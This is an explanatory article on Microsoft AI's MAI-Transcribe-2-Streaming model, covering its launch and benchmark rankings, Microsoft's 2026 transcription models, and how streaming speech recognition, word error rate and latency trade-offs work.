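# MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, Microsoft's real-time transcription model

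## What Microsoft released, and the terms needed to follow it

Microsoft AI released MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, a speech-to-text model, on 1 October 2026. It is the division's first model to transcribe speech while the speaker is still talking. Two text-to-speech models, MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, came out the same day and generate spoken audio from text. The main customers for all three are developers of voice agents, which are programs that hold a spoken conversation and can act on it, for instance by looking up an order.

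Microsoft AI, headed by Mustafa Suleyman, is the part of Microsoft that builds the company's own AI models. Artificial Analysis is an independent firm that tests AI models and the services that host them, and publishes comparisons of their quality, speed and price.

Microsoft AI's *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026) states the launch's main claim in its title. Artificial Analysis itself announced the ranking the same day, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) reproduced. The post ranked the model first for accuracy on AA-WER Streaming, the firm's test of streaming speech-to-text models, with an error rate of 2.5%. The test uses only English speech, while the model covers 60 languages.

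*微软上新三款语音AI模型*, 李's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, includes two other figures from the launch, both from Microsoft's own measurements. Microsoft says the first words appear a little over 100 milliseconds after the model receives audio, and that in its internal tests of dictation and captioning, text appeared about twice as fast as the closest competitor's.

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is the real-time version of MAI-Transcribe-2. The earlier model came out in September and worked only on complete recordings, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026). Most of what is new in the streaming model comes from transcribing speech in real time rather than from a complete recording.

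### Batch and streaming transcription

Suppose someone calls a railway's booking line and says, "I need two seats on the night train to Bergen." The sentence takes about three seconds to say.

Batch transcription works on a complete recording. The booking software waits until the caller has finished, sends all three seconds of audio to the model and gets a single text back. The third word of the sentence could be "two", "to" or "too", which sound the same, but this causes little trouble because the model has the whole sentence, including the word "seats", before it writes anything.

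Waiting for the complete audio isn't a problem when the recording already exists. Microsoft's *speech to text*, the documentation for its older Azure speech service, recommends batch transcription for prerecorded lecture videos, and real-time transcription for live captions and for helping call-centre staff during a call. Batch models can also process long recordings very quickly. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*, lists ten seconds of processing for an hour of audio. In a conversation, though, a batch model can't start processing until the caller stops talking.

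Streaming transcription runs while the audio is still arriving. The software sends the model a thin slice of sound at a time (Artificial Analysis normally uses slices of 20 milliseconds in its tests), and the model writes what it can from the audio so far. For the call to the railway, the two methods might compare like this, with times chosen for illustration:

| Seconds since the caller began | Streaming transcription | Batch transcription |
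|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | I need to | nothing yet |
| 1.2 | I need two seats | nothing yet |
| 2.2 | I need two seats on the night | nothing yet |
| 3.0 (caller stops) | I need two seats on the night train to | nothing yet |
| shortly afterwards | I need two seats on the night train to Bergen | I need two seats on the night train to Bergen |

At 0.7 seconds, the model's guess of "I need to" was reasonable because many English sentences begin that way. Half a second later, the word "seats" made that guess unlikely, and the model replaced it. A partial transcript is provisional text like this, which the model may still change as more audio arrives. A final transcript is text that the model has confirmed and will not change. In a long turn, the model may issue several finals in sequence, each covering a stretch of speech, and the software joins them.

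Final text is text the model will no longer change, but it can still be wrong. If the model mishears a caller and confirms "two seats on the night train to Berlin", the mistake stays in the transcript. The label is still useful to developers because it marks the point after which waiting longer will not improve the text. Live captions can show partials immediately, though a word will occasionally change on the screen. A program that charges a credit card has more reason to wait for the final text.

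Latency is the delay before output arrives, and Microsoft and Artificial Analysis measure it from different starting points. Microsoft's figure of a little over 100 milliseconds is counted from when the model receives audio, so it measures how soon words begin to appear while the caller is talking. Artificial Analysis's figure of 0.13 seconds for the same model is counted from the end of speech, so it measures how long confirmed text takes to arrive after the caller stops. The two figures are close by coincidence, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

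### Deciding that the speaker has finished

A person or a program has to determine when the speech has ended. This usually starts with a voice activity detector, a small program that checks from moment to moment whether the audio contains speech. It analyzes the sound without interpreting what the words mean.

That is a serious limitation when people pause. A caller may say "I need two seats on the", stop for a second to look at a calendar, and continue with "night train to Bergen". During that second the detector correctly reports that nobody is speaking, but the caller isn't done. Endpointing is the separate decision that a speaker has finished a turn, and it requires more than a momentary silence.

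The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for a fixed stretch of silence, such as half a second. If the wait is too short, the agent talks over callers who pause to think. If it is too long, every reply is delayed, and a faster speech-to-text model doesn't shorten that delay. More careful systems also check the words, because a caller who pauses after "on the" almost certainly hasn't finished.

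Developers often want to decide for themselves how to detect the end of a turn. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* notes that many of them run a separate endpointing model, tuned to how quickly the agent should respond. When that model judges that the turn has ended, the agent signals the speech-to-text model to produce its final transcript at once. Artificial Analysis imitates this arrangement in its test, using a detector named Silero VAD to trigger the signal. It starts timing the final transcript only after the signal is sent, so the 0.13 seconds exclude the time a real agent takes to decide whether the caller has finished. In a system with a half-second silence rule, that time would be most of the wait.

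### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. It compares the model's text with a reference transcript that a person has checked:

WER = (S + I + D) ÷ N

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), I is the number of insertions (a word that nobody said), D is the number of deletions (a spoken word that is missing), and N is the number of words in the reference. A lower figure is better.

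The railway sentence has ten words. Suppose a poor model returns "I need to seats on night train to Bergen and". Lining up the two texts gives:

| Spoken | I | need | two | seats | on | the | night | train | to | Bergen | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | I | need | to | seats | on | – | night | train | to | Bergen | and |
| Error | | | S | | | D | | | | | I |

There is one substitution ("to" for "two"), one deletion ("the") and one insertion ("and", perhaps from a noise on the line). The word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10, or 30%.

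Scoring software lines up the two texts by finding the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other, called the Levenshtein distance. If it instead compared the first word with the first, the second with the second and so on, the missing "the" would shift every later word, and six of the ten words would be marked wrong. Artificial Analysis also removes differences of style before counting errors. It converts everything to lower case, drops fillers such as "uh" and treats "twenty five" and "25" as the same, so a model that wrote "2 seats" would not be penalized.

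A 2.5% error rate means one error for every forty words spoken. That is very good, but the errors add up over a whole conversation. If errors were independent, a ten-word request would contain at least one about 22% of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰). In practice, errors cluster in noisy or difficult passages, so the true share is probably lower.

WER can exceed 100% because the denominator counts only the words the speaker said, while the model can insert any number of extra words. If a caller with the radio on answers "yes" and the model writes "yes and now the weather", the transcript has four insertions against one reference word, a WER of 400%.

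The more important weakness for voice agents is that the formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose the speaker says "the account number is four seven one nine", and one model drops "the" while another writes "five" instead of "nine". Counting each digit as a word, both models make one error in eight words and score 12.5%, but the first transcript is still usable and the second has the wrong account number.

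This also happens in practice. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test that the company Besimple built from 300 recordings of English workplace speech. The recordings contain 1,482 marked values that software would need exactly, such as phone numbers and file paths. Two well-known speech-to-text models, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet's only 78.81%. A language model judged the transcripts, which adds some noise, but 8.5 percentage points is a large gap. Neither model is Microsoft's, but the result is a reason to be careful with any ranking by WER alone, including one that Microsoft's model leads.

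### Where the three models fit in a voice agent

A voice agent usually chains three models. A speech-to-text model converts the caller's speech to text. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes the text to determine what the caller wants, uses other software if necessary, and generates a reply. A text-to-speech model then converts the reply to speech.

In the railway example, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming would transcribe the request "I need two seats on the night train to Bergen" and pass the text to a language model. The language model would query the booking system, find that seats are available and write a sentence offering them. Either of the new voice models could then speak that sentence. MAI-Voice-2.1 is more expressive, while MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash is faster and cheaper. None of the three releases is a language model, so a developer has to add one from Microsoft or another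 company.

A caller notices only the total silence between the end of the question and the start of the answer, and every stage adds to it. According to 李, Microsoft presents the streaming model and the Flash voice as a pair because time saved on transcription and speech generation can be used for reasoning, using tools and checking the answer. Artificial Analysis gave much the same rationale when it introduced its test in June in *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026).

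An alternative to the chain is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and generates a spoken response directly, without separate models for transcription and voice. Microsoft also sells access to one of these, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, which Microsoft's *gpt realtime 2* describes as a low-latency model for conversation. The chain has more steps, but it lets a developer replace any one part and log or check the text that passes between the parts.

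It also lets a mistake in the first part spread to the others, a danger that Artificial Analysis raised in the same June announcement. If the speech-to-text model transcribes "Bergen" as "Berlin", the language model may search the Berlin timetable correctly, and the voice model will clearly read out a departure time for the wrong city. An agent can guard against this by repeating the destination back to the caller before it books, though this adds another exchange.

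## Microsoft's transcription models from April to December 2026

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming was the fourth speech-to-text model that Microsoft AI released in six months, and a fifth followed in December. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is the only one of the five designed for live audio.

| Model | Release, 2026 | Languages | Average WER on FLEURS | Artificial Analysis WER and rank at release | Speed | Price per hour of audio |
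|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | 2 April | 25 | lowest of five models | 3.0%, fourth | 69 × real time | $0.36 |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | 2 June | 43 | 4.86% (43 languages) | 2.4%, third | 276 × real time | $0.36 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 3 September | 60 | 5.2% (60 languages) | 2.0%, second | 411 × real time | $0.10 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 1 October | 60 | – | 2.5%, first (streaming test) | final text 0.13 s after speech ends | $0.54 |
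| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | 3 December | 65 | 4.5% (64 languages) | – | over 600 × real time (Microsoft's figure) | $0.10 |

The two accuracy columns come from different tests. The FLEURS results are from Microsoft's own tests on a public collection of sentences read aloud in many languages. Artificial Analysis tests only English and has separate rankings for complete recordings, called AA-WER, and for streaming, so the streaming model can be first in its ranking with an error rate of 2.5% while MAI-Transcribe-2 is second on AA-WER with 2.0%.

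### From 25 languages to 60

Microsoft AI's *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) described MAI-Transcribe-1 as the most accurate model in the world across 25 languages. By Microsoft's figures, it had the best average accuracy, but Suleyman (2026) wrote in a footnote to *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* that it came first in 11 of the 25.

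The model also did less well in the outside test. Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) ranked it fourth, with an error rate of 3.0%. Scribe v2, from the speech AI company ElevenLabs, was first with 2.3%, while models from Google and the French company Mistral were ahead of Microsoft's by only a tenth of a percentage point.

MAI-Transcribe-1.5 added 18 languages and keyword biasing, which lets a developer give the model a list of names or technical terms to expect. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) gives an example from a meeting, where the model wrote "Oif" for Aoife and "Societal" for Xochitl without a list, but spelled both correctly when given a list of 18 names. Microsoft reported that biasing cut errors on the FLEURS benchmark by up to 30%, though it helps only if the developer knows in advance which names will come up.

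Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) ranked the new model third by error rate, behind Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (1.7%) and Scribe v2 (2.2%). It was more than twice as fast as any other model in the top ten. Of the test's three parts, it placed lowest on AA-AgentTalk, which consists of speech directed at voice agents. It came fifth there, despite an error rate of only 2.0%.

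MAI-Transcribe-2 raised the number of supported languages to 60 and added diarization, which labels who said what. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), it also timestamps every word and can transcribe speakers who switch languages mid-conversation. Developers can choose a "verbatim" transcript, which keeps filler words and false starts, or a "clean" one, which omits the fillers.

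The price fell by 72%, from $0.36 to $0.10 an hour, in an offer lasting until the end of the year. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* (2026) listed comparable models from ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google at $0.22 to $0.30 an hour. Microsoft's model also had a lower error rate than all three on Artificial Analysis's test of English transcription.

The FLEURS average rose from 4.86% to 5.2%, but the two figures cover different languages, so the rise doesn't show that accuracy fell. The 17 languages that MAI-Transcribe-2 added include Afrikaans and Armenian, for which eWeek listed error rates of 13.1% and 12.6%, compared with 2.8% for French. Microsoft AI reports that the model averages 3.4% on the 25 most widely used languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made about half as many errors in Armenian, so a company with Armenian customers would still have reason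 to choose another model.

The speeds in the table are the seconds of audio a model transcribes per second of processing, so at a factor of 411, an hour of audio takes about nine seconds. Artificial Analysis continues to repeat these measurements, and the results change as the service changes. MAI-Transcribe-1.5, for example, ran at 276 times real time in June but 190 times in eWeek's September comparison.

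### Streaming was on the list from the start

Microsoft told developers on release day that the first model lacked a real-time mode. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026) lists real-time transcription, diarization and context biasing (also called keyword biasing) as planned features. The Letter Two's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Transcribe-1 Speech-to-Text Model* (2026) also described a batch model with streaming to come. It mentioned that the model had a bidirectional encoder, which uses the sound both before and after each moment and therefore suits complete recordings.

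Microsoft added keyword biasing in June and diarization in September. Its June announcement again listed streaming among the next steps, this time with voice agents as an intended use.

In the meantime, Microsoft suggested a workaround for live captions, in which developers cut the incoming audio into short pieces and send each one to the batch model as if it were a complete recording. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) still recommended this in September.

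The method works, but short pieces can leave the model without the context it needs. If the software cuts the railway caller's sentence every second, one piece might end at "I need two", before the word "seats" shows that "two" is the right spelling. A cut can also fall in the middle of a word. Longer pieces give the model more context, but the captions appear later because the software has to wait for each piece to fill.

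MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming removed the need for this in October. Microsoft released it as a separate model rather than a new mode of MAI-Transcribe-2. The streaming model costs more than five times as much per hour and has neither diarization nor keyword biasing, the two other features Microsoft had promised in April.

### MAI-Transcribe-2.5 and the position in December

MAI-Transcribe-2.5, the newest model in the family, entered public preview on 3 December. Its main improvements, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), are five more languages, keyword lists of up to 10,000 terms and the ability to transcribe an hour of audio in under six seconds. The previous keyword limit was 200 terms, according to Cornelißen's *Microsoft transkribiert für 10 Cent pro Stunde* (2026). A hospital could now load the names of thousands of medicines instead of only the most important ones. Microsoft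 also reports 66% fewer errors in assigning words to speakers in complex meetings.

The word error rate fell by 23% on the 60 languages that MAI-Transcribe-2 already covered. If that figure refers to FLEURS, the average for those languages is now about 4.0%. The published average of 4.5% also includes four of the five new languages, so the error rate on those four would have to average around 12%. Microsoft left the fifth, Serbian, out of the published average because some models write it in Cyrillic and others in Latin letters.

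Nearly all of these figures are Microsoft's own, and Cornelißen noted on 7 December that an independent comparison was still to come. Microsoft cites one result it describes as independent, which is first place on a DavidAI leaderboard that uses unscripted conversations between native speakers of 21 languages.

Microsoft's speed claims are hard to reconcile. In September, it said MAI-Transcribe-2 was ten times as fast as OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe. In December, it said MAI-Transcribe-2.5 was twice as fast as MAI-Transcribe-2 but nearly nine times as fast as GPT-Transcribe. Either OpenAI's service had become more than twice as fast in three months, or Microsoft had measured speed differently. A difference in measurement is quite possible, because Microsoft took some of its December figures from Artificial Analysis and others from internal tests.

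MAI-Transcribe-2.5 appears to be only a batch model. Cornelißen reports that developers select it in Azure's Fast Transcription interface, which accepts recorded files. Microsoft's announcement mentions no streaming mode, and its examples describe transcripts that are ready as soon as a meeting or call ends.

The announcement's recommendation of the model for voice agents isn't evidence that it supports streaming, because Microsoft also recommended MAI-Transcribe-1 for voice agents when real-time transcription was only planned. An agent can use a batch model if it waits for the user to finish speaking. Developers who want text while the user is still speaking still need MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, even though it belongs to the previous generation.

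In one sentence on its product page, Microsoft AI credits "MAI Transcribe 2.1" with the lowest error rate on FLEURS, but the page's table of models lists only MAI-Transcribe-2 and the streaming model. The number of languages and the four rivals in that sentence match those in the September announcement of MAI-Transcribe-2. Cornelißen counts MAI-Transcribe-2.5 as the fourth generation, which leaves no place for a 2.1 between it and MAI-Transcribe-2. The name probably refers to a minor update of MAI-Transcribe-2 or is a mistake.

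Microsoft AI also announced seven models on 17 November at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference for customers and developers. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) first lists a model for computer security, two for programming and one for images. The other three are unlikely to include a newer streaming transcription model, because the website's menu continued to direct visitors interested in transcription to MAI-Transcribe-2, and in early December the only streaming model on the product page was still the one from October.

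The same menu includes MAI-Realtime-1, a speech-to-speech model, so Microsoft now has models of its own for both ways of building a voice agent.

### Why Microsoft builds speech models while selling OpenAI's

OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, also competes with it in transcription, offering GPT Transcribe for recordings and GPT Live Transcribe for live speech. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that GPT Transcribe has an error rate of 3.31% on Artificial Analysis's test and costs the equivalent of $0.27 an hour. Microsoft has said in several launches that its models beat GPT Transcribe.

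Microsoft's stated reasons for developing its own models are mostly practical. Suleyman wrote in April that the company was rapidly deploying them in its consumer and business products and wanted to pass the gains in speed and efficiency on to outside customers. He also presented the models as "Humanist AI", which he described as putting people at the centre and training for practical use. This broad aim does little to explain why Microsoft needed a new speech-to-text model.

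Cost is a more specific explanation. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1* claims that the first model achieved competitive accuracy at close to half the GPU cost of leading systems (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models). A company that transcribes large numbers of its customers' meetings would save money with such a model even if no outside developer bought it. The later temporary cut to $0.10 an hour is consistent with this, although Microsoft could also have been taking a loss to win customers. At Ignite, Microsoft AI said it had priced its new models low because customers' spending on AI was growing rapidly.

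Outside commentators have focused more on Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. TheHuman2AI's *Microsoft launches MAI-Transcribe-1 and two additional foundational AI models* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes Microsoft's effort to develop its own abilities alongside the existing partnership. In October, 24/7 Wall St. went further and called the streaming model's first place "one more piece of the stack it no longer needs OpenAI for".

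That probably exaggerates the change for transcription. Microsoft already had its older Azure speech service, and it said MAI-Transcribe-1 was 2.5 times faster than that service's Fast option. The new models therefore replaced or supplemented Microsoft's own technology at least as much as OpenAI's. MAI-Realtime-1 is a better example of growing independence, because Microsoft also sells OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 for the same kind of conversation, though offering both doesn't mean Microsoft intends to drop OpenAI's model.

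### Use in Microsoft's own products

The clearest evidence of use inside Microsoft is for the two earliest models. In April, Microsoft AI said it was phasing MAI-Transcribe-1 into Teams, its meeting and chat software, and into the voice mode of Copilot, its AI assistant. In June, it said it was integrating MAI-Transcribe-1.5 into both products and into GitHub, its platform for programmers, and Dynamics 365 Contact Centre, its customer service software.

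Both statements describe work in progress and don't show how many users received the new models, or whether Teams and Copilot later moved to a newer version. When eWeek covered the release of MAI-Transcribe-2 in September, Microsoft had not said whether the model would replace the existing transcription technology in Teams or in Nuance, its speech recognition subsidiary. The December announcement of MAI-Transcribe-2.5 names only services that give outside developers access to the model: Microsoft's Foundry platform, OpenRouter and Vercel.

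## How a streaming model turns incoming audio into text

Most streaming speech-to-text models follow the same broad steps and differ mainly in how much audio they receive before outputting a word. Researchers have described these steps in detail for other models, but Microsoft's design may differ.

### From sound to a first guess

Suppose a bakery phones its supplier's voice agent to say, "The flour and yeast never arrived this morning." The phone or computer measures the sound at the microphone, commonly 16,000 times a second, and sends the measurements in short slices. At that rate, a 20-millisecond slice holds 320 measurements.

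These raw numbers are a poor basis for recognizing words, because the same word gives very different numbers each time someone says it. Most systems therefore first calculate, about every 10 milliseconds, how much energy the sound has in each of several dozen frequency bands. The results are called sound features. A vowel appears as energy at a few particular frequencies, and an "s" as a burst of energy at high ones.

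The encoder, a neural network, then turns the features into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Each vector describes one short moment of audio, taking into account the sounds around it. Those sounds matter because people pronounce the same letter differently in different contexts, as with the "t" in "two" and "water".

The decoder then uses the encoder's vectors and the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Many decoders keep several candidate transcripts at once, a method called beam search, and the software displays the one with the highest score.

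"Flour" and "flower" sound the same in most accents, so only the other words can separate them. Suppose the decoder at first gives "the flower" a probability of 60% and "the flour" 40%. The display shows "the flower". Then the caller says "and yeast". If the decoder gives those two words a probability of 5% after "the flour" and only 0.1% after "the flower", the scores become:

- the flour and yeast: 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02
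- the flower and yeast: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006

"Flour" is now ahead by more than thirty to one, so the text on the screen changes. The table below illustrates how the whole sentence might appear on the screen, using invented times rather than output from a real model.

| Seconds since the caller began | Final text | Provisional text after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | – | The |
| 0.7 | – | The flower |
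| 1.0 | The | flower and |
| 1.5 | The | flour and yeast |
| 2.0 | The flour and yeast | never |
| 2.6 | The flour and yeast never arrived | this |
| shortly after the caller stops | The flour and yeast never arrived this morning | – |

The correction at 1.5 seconds was possible only because "flower" was still provisional. A system can confirm words once they appear in all its remaining candidates, a certain amount of further audio has arrived, or the agent signals that the turn has ended.

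Some systems produce the final text in a second step. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech-to-text model from Alibaba's Qwen team that writes provisional text from short pieces of audio as they arrive, then recognizes the speech using the context of the full utterance. The speaker sees words immediately, and the final text has some of the advantages of batch transcription. However, the second step can't finish until the speaker does, so it probably lengthens the wait for final text.

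### Why a batch model cannot simply run live

A bidirectional encoder, like the one The Letter Two described in MAI-Transcribe-1, can use the whole recording to compute the vector for each moment. The sound of "yeast" can therefore affect the vector for "flour" before the decoder outputs any text, which helps a lot when the recording is complete.

With live audio, the later sound doesn't exist yet. A developer could rerun the model on all the audio so far whenever a new slice arrives, but the encoder would have to start from the beginning each time, because each new slice can change the vectors for every earlier moment.

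A ten-second turn contains 500 slices of 20 milliseconds, so rerunning the model on the whole turn so far after each slice means processing 2,505 seconds of audio. At 69 times real time, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for MAI-Transcribe-1, that would take about 36 seconds, and the text would fall further and further behind the speaker. Running the model every half-second reduces the total to 105 seconds of audio, which is feasible but still more than ten times the work of transcribing the turn once.

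A second difficulty is that a batch model is trained on complete recordings, while live audio nearly always breaks off mid-phrase or mid-word. For the newest audio, the encoder also lacks the later sound it normally uses. The model is therefore most likely to make mistakes in the newest words, which live captions need next.

An ordinary batch decoder has to transcribe all the audio it receives, so it can't put off a decision. A streaming model needs a way to stop and wait. The model in *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) can produce a special marker that pauses its output until the next piece of audio arrives. The surrounding software must still detect the end of speech and release the last words.

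### Encoders with a short look-ahead

The most direct solution is an encoder that uses only past audio, so it calculates each vector once and never has to change it. This reduces accuracy, because the sound just after a word often helps to identify it. Many designs therefore allow the encoder a short look-ahead at the audio that follows.

The streaming version of Qwen-Audio-3.1 processes audio in short chunks and lets the encoder use a limited amount of sound after each one, called the look-ahead. Developers can adjust both lengths. If the chunk is 320 milliseconds long and the look-ahead is 160, the encoder can start on a chunk only when all 480 milliseconds have arrived. The delay before computation starts is therefore 480 milliseconds for a sound at the beginning of the chunk and 160 for a sound at the end.

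Look-ahead can also add up across the encoder's layers. If each of twelve layers uses 40 milliseconds of later sound from the layer below, the top layer depends on audio 480 milliseconds ahead. Blockwise encoders prevent this by confining all the layers to the same block of audio. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (2026) tested a blockwise encoder with blocks of 40 frames (short time steps), of which 16 were look-ahead.

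The block size is part of the encoder's structure, so every word gets the same look-ahead, even though "yeast" is easy to recognize from its own sound and "flour" needs two more words. The model in *Selective Lookahead* therefore uses a learned rule for when to wait for more audio before committing to a token. Its encoder must look only a limited distance ahead, because otherwise each extra chunk could change vectors arbitrarily far back, as happens when a batch model is run live.

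### Transducers

A transducer is a model whose decoder moves through the audio one frame at a time. At each frame, the decoder produces either a token or a "blank", which adds no text and moves the decoder to the next frame. After producing a token, it stays at the same frame and produces another output.

The choice depends on the encoder's vector for the current frame, *h*ₜ, and on a second vector, *g*ᵤ, that summarizes the *u* tokens written so far. A small network called the joint network, *J*, combines the two and gives a score to each possible output *k*, including the blank. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1:

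P(*k* | *t*, *u*) = softmax(*J*(*h*ₜ, *g*ᵤ))ₖ

For the words "flour and", the output might be blank, blank, "flour", blank, "and", blank. Another sequence could have "flour" one frame later and give the same text. Training adds up the probabilities of all sequences that produce the correct text, so nobody has to mark when each word should appear.

Transducer training rewards the right words regardless of when the model outputs them. Since more audio makes a word easier to recognize, transducers tend to output words late. The FastEmit training method counters this by favouring early output. *Selective Lookahead* included a FastEmit transducer as a reference point and noted that the timing of its output is fixed during training. A developer can't later make such a model wait longer on difficult words.

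Transducers suit live audio because they only move forward through it, but they need an encoder that can work before the recording ends. A bidirectional encoder can't, because its output for even the first frame depends on the end of the recording. A transducer that uses beam search can also revise text it has already displayed, since a different candidate may become the highest-scoring one.

### Writing at a fixed delay

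Another group of models treats audio and text as two parallel streams, with the text following at a fixed delay. At each step, the model receives the next piece of audio and outputs either a text token or a filler token that stands for no text. If the delay is 480 milliseconds, the model can use up to 480 milliseconds of audio past the point it is transcribing.

These models usually don't change a word after they output it. In the bakery's sentence, "yeast" comes about 0.8 seconds after "flour". A model with a delay of 480 milliseconds would have to output "flour" or "flower" before "yeast" arrived, whereas a delay of 2.4 seconds would leave more than enough time to use it.

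*X2-Turn* (2026) combines a delay of this kind with endpointing. Its model transcribes the speech and predicts whether the speaker has finished a turn. Shortening the delay from 480 to 320 milliseconds made the model respond much sooner and made its turn predictions only slightly less accurate.

The delay in a model's settings can be very different from the wait a user experiences. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) measured that wait for each word as follows:

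emission delay = length of audio received when the model commits the word − time at which the word ended in the audio

At a nominal delay of 80 milliseconds, the median delay was 0.77 seconds, nearly ten times as long. The setting limits how far ahead the model can look, but the model can still write fillers instead of writing a word at the first opportunity.

The measure covers only words that match the reference transcript, because a word the model missed has no time of appearance. A model trained only to reduce its average delay could therefore do so by leaving out words it would have written late. The paper's training method includes a safeguard against this, and the same weakness is a reason to look at delay and word error rate together.

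### How much accuracy a shorter wait costs

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) and *X2-Turn* each give error rates for the same streaming system at different delays. The first used the Qwen team's internal recordings, and the second used public Mandarin recordings. For Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, researchers usually report a character error rate instead of a word error rate.

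| Model and test | Error at the shorter delay | Error at the longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, English | 13.38% (400 ms) | 11.78% (not streaming) |
| *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, Chinese | 9.24% (400 ms) | 8.03% (not streaming) |
| *X2-Turn*, AISHELL-1 (read sentences) | 2.57% (480 ms) | 1.48% (2,400 ms) |
| *X2-Turn*, WenetSpeech (meetings) | 9.25% (480 ms) | 7.68% (2,400 ms) |
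| *X2-Turn*, AISHELL-4 (meetings) | 18.72% (480 ms) | 16.42% (2,400 ms) |

Qwen's model made about 14% more errors in English and 15% more in Chinese when it streamed. For *X2-Turn*, the shorter delay raised errors by 74% on the read sentences, but by only 20% and 14% on the two sets of meetings. This is probably because clear speech produces few errors, so those caused by missing context make up a larger share, whereas many errors in meetings come from noise and overlapping voices and would occur even with a longer delay.

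Accuracy also depends on training. The *X2-Turn* figures are for the model after its first stage of training. After the second stage, its error rate on AISHELL-1 at a 480-millisecond delay rose to 3.94%, a bigger change than the longer delay produced. The error rate may have risen because the same model was trained to predict turns as well as words.

A model can also balance accuracy and delay better by varying how long it waits before writing. *X2Streaming-ASR* (2026) trained a model to wait only when it is uncertain. On AISHELL-1, its character error rate was 1.53%, and characters appeared on average 32 milliseconds after the speaker finished them. With a fixed wait of 80 milliseconds, the same model's error rate was 3.48%. A much longer fixed wait reduced the error rate to 1.58%, but the average delay was 401 milliseconds.

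The delay averaged 32 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of characters took 320 milliseconds or more. Training affected both delay and accuracy. A version from an earlier stage of training had an average delay of 4 milliseconds but an error rate of 6.27%, while a version trained with a reward for the whole sentence had an error rate of 1.09% and an average delay of 346 milliseconds. AISHELL-1 is an easy test, so these results may not carry over to a noisy phone call.

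### How often the displayed text changes

Captions are hard to read when words keep changing, and a voice agent that acts on early text may act on a word that later disappears. Word error rate doesn't measure these changes when it compares only the final text with the reference. The bakery's transcript has a word error rate of 0%, even though "flower" was on the screen for most of a second.

A simple way to measure stability is to divide the number of displayed words that the model later changed by the number of words in the final text. In the bakery's sentence, the model changed one word out of eight, or 12.5%.

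Another measure, called normalized erasure, comes from research on live translation. It counts the words that someone would have to delete from the end of the displayed text before typing the new version:

normalized erasure = total words deleted over all updates ÷ words in the final text

Changing "The flower and" to "The flour and yeast" requires deleting two words, "flower" and "and", so the normalized erasure is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If the model had made the same correction at 2.6 seconds, after displaying "The flower and yeast never arrived this", it would have had to delete six words, and the normalized erasure would be 0.75. The metric is therefore higher for late corrections, which makes sense for captions because the reader has already read past the error.

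A model that never changes its released text is perfectly stable, but its early mistakes remain. It can also hold words back until it is more certain of them. *Confucius4-R2T2* measured the effect of this delay in a model that only adds to the text it has released. The developer can choose how many of the newest tokens the model withholds, without retraining it. When the model received audio in 160-millisecond chunks, withholding one token reduced errors by about a tenth and added a few tenths of a second to the average delay.

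That delay doesn't include computing time, so a real user would wait somewhat longer. It also varies by speaker, because one token covers more time in slow speech than in fast speech. In the paper's comparison of models that use short chunks, those that never changed text after releasing it similarly tended to produce text sooner but make more errors.

Microsoft AI's product page gives no figure for how often MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming changes its early text. Artificial Analysis publishes an error rate for that text, but it measures only accuracy.

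### What Microsoft has disclosed

The product page also omits the streaming model's architecture, size and training data. Microsoft AI's model cards for its two batch models, MAI-Transcribe-1 and MAI-Transcribe-2, omit the same details.

Besides the bidirectional encoder, The Letter Two's article on MAI-Transcribe-1 mentions a text decoder built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The training data combined human-curated and machine-generated transcripts. These details may not apply to MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which came out six months later. In June, Microsoft AI described its planned streaming interface as "moving beyond the current batch-first approach", but didn't explain what would change inside the model.

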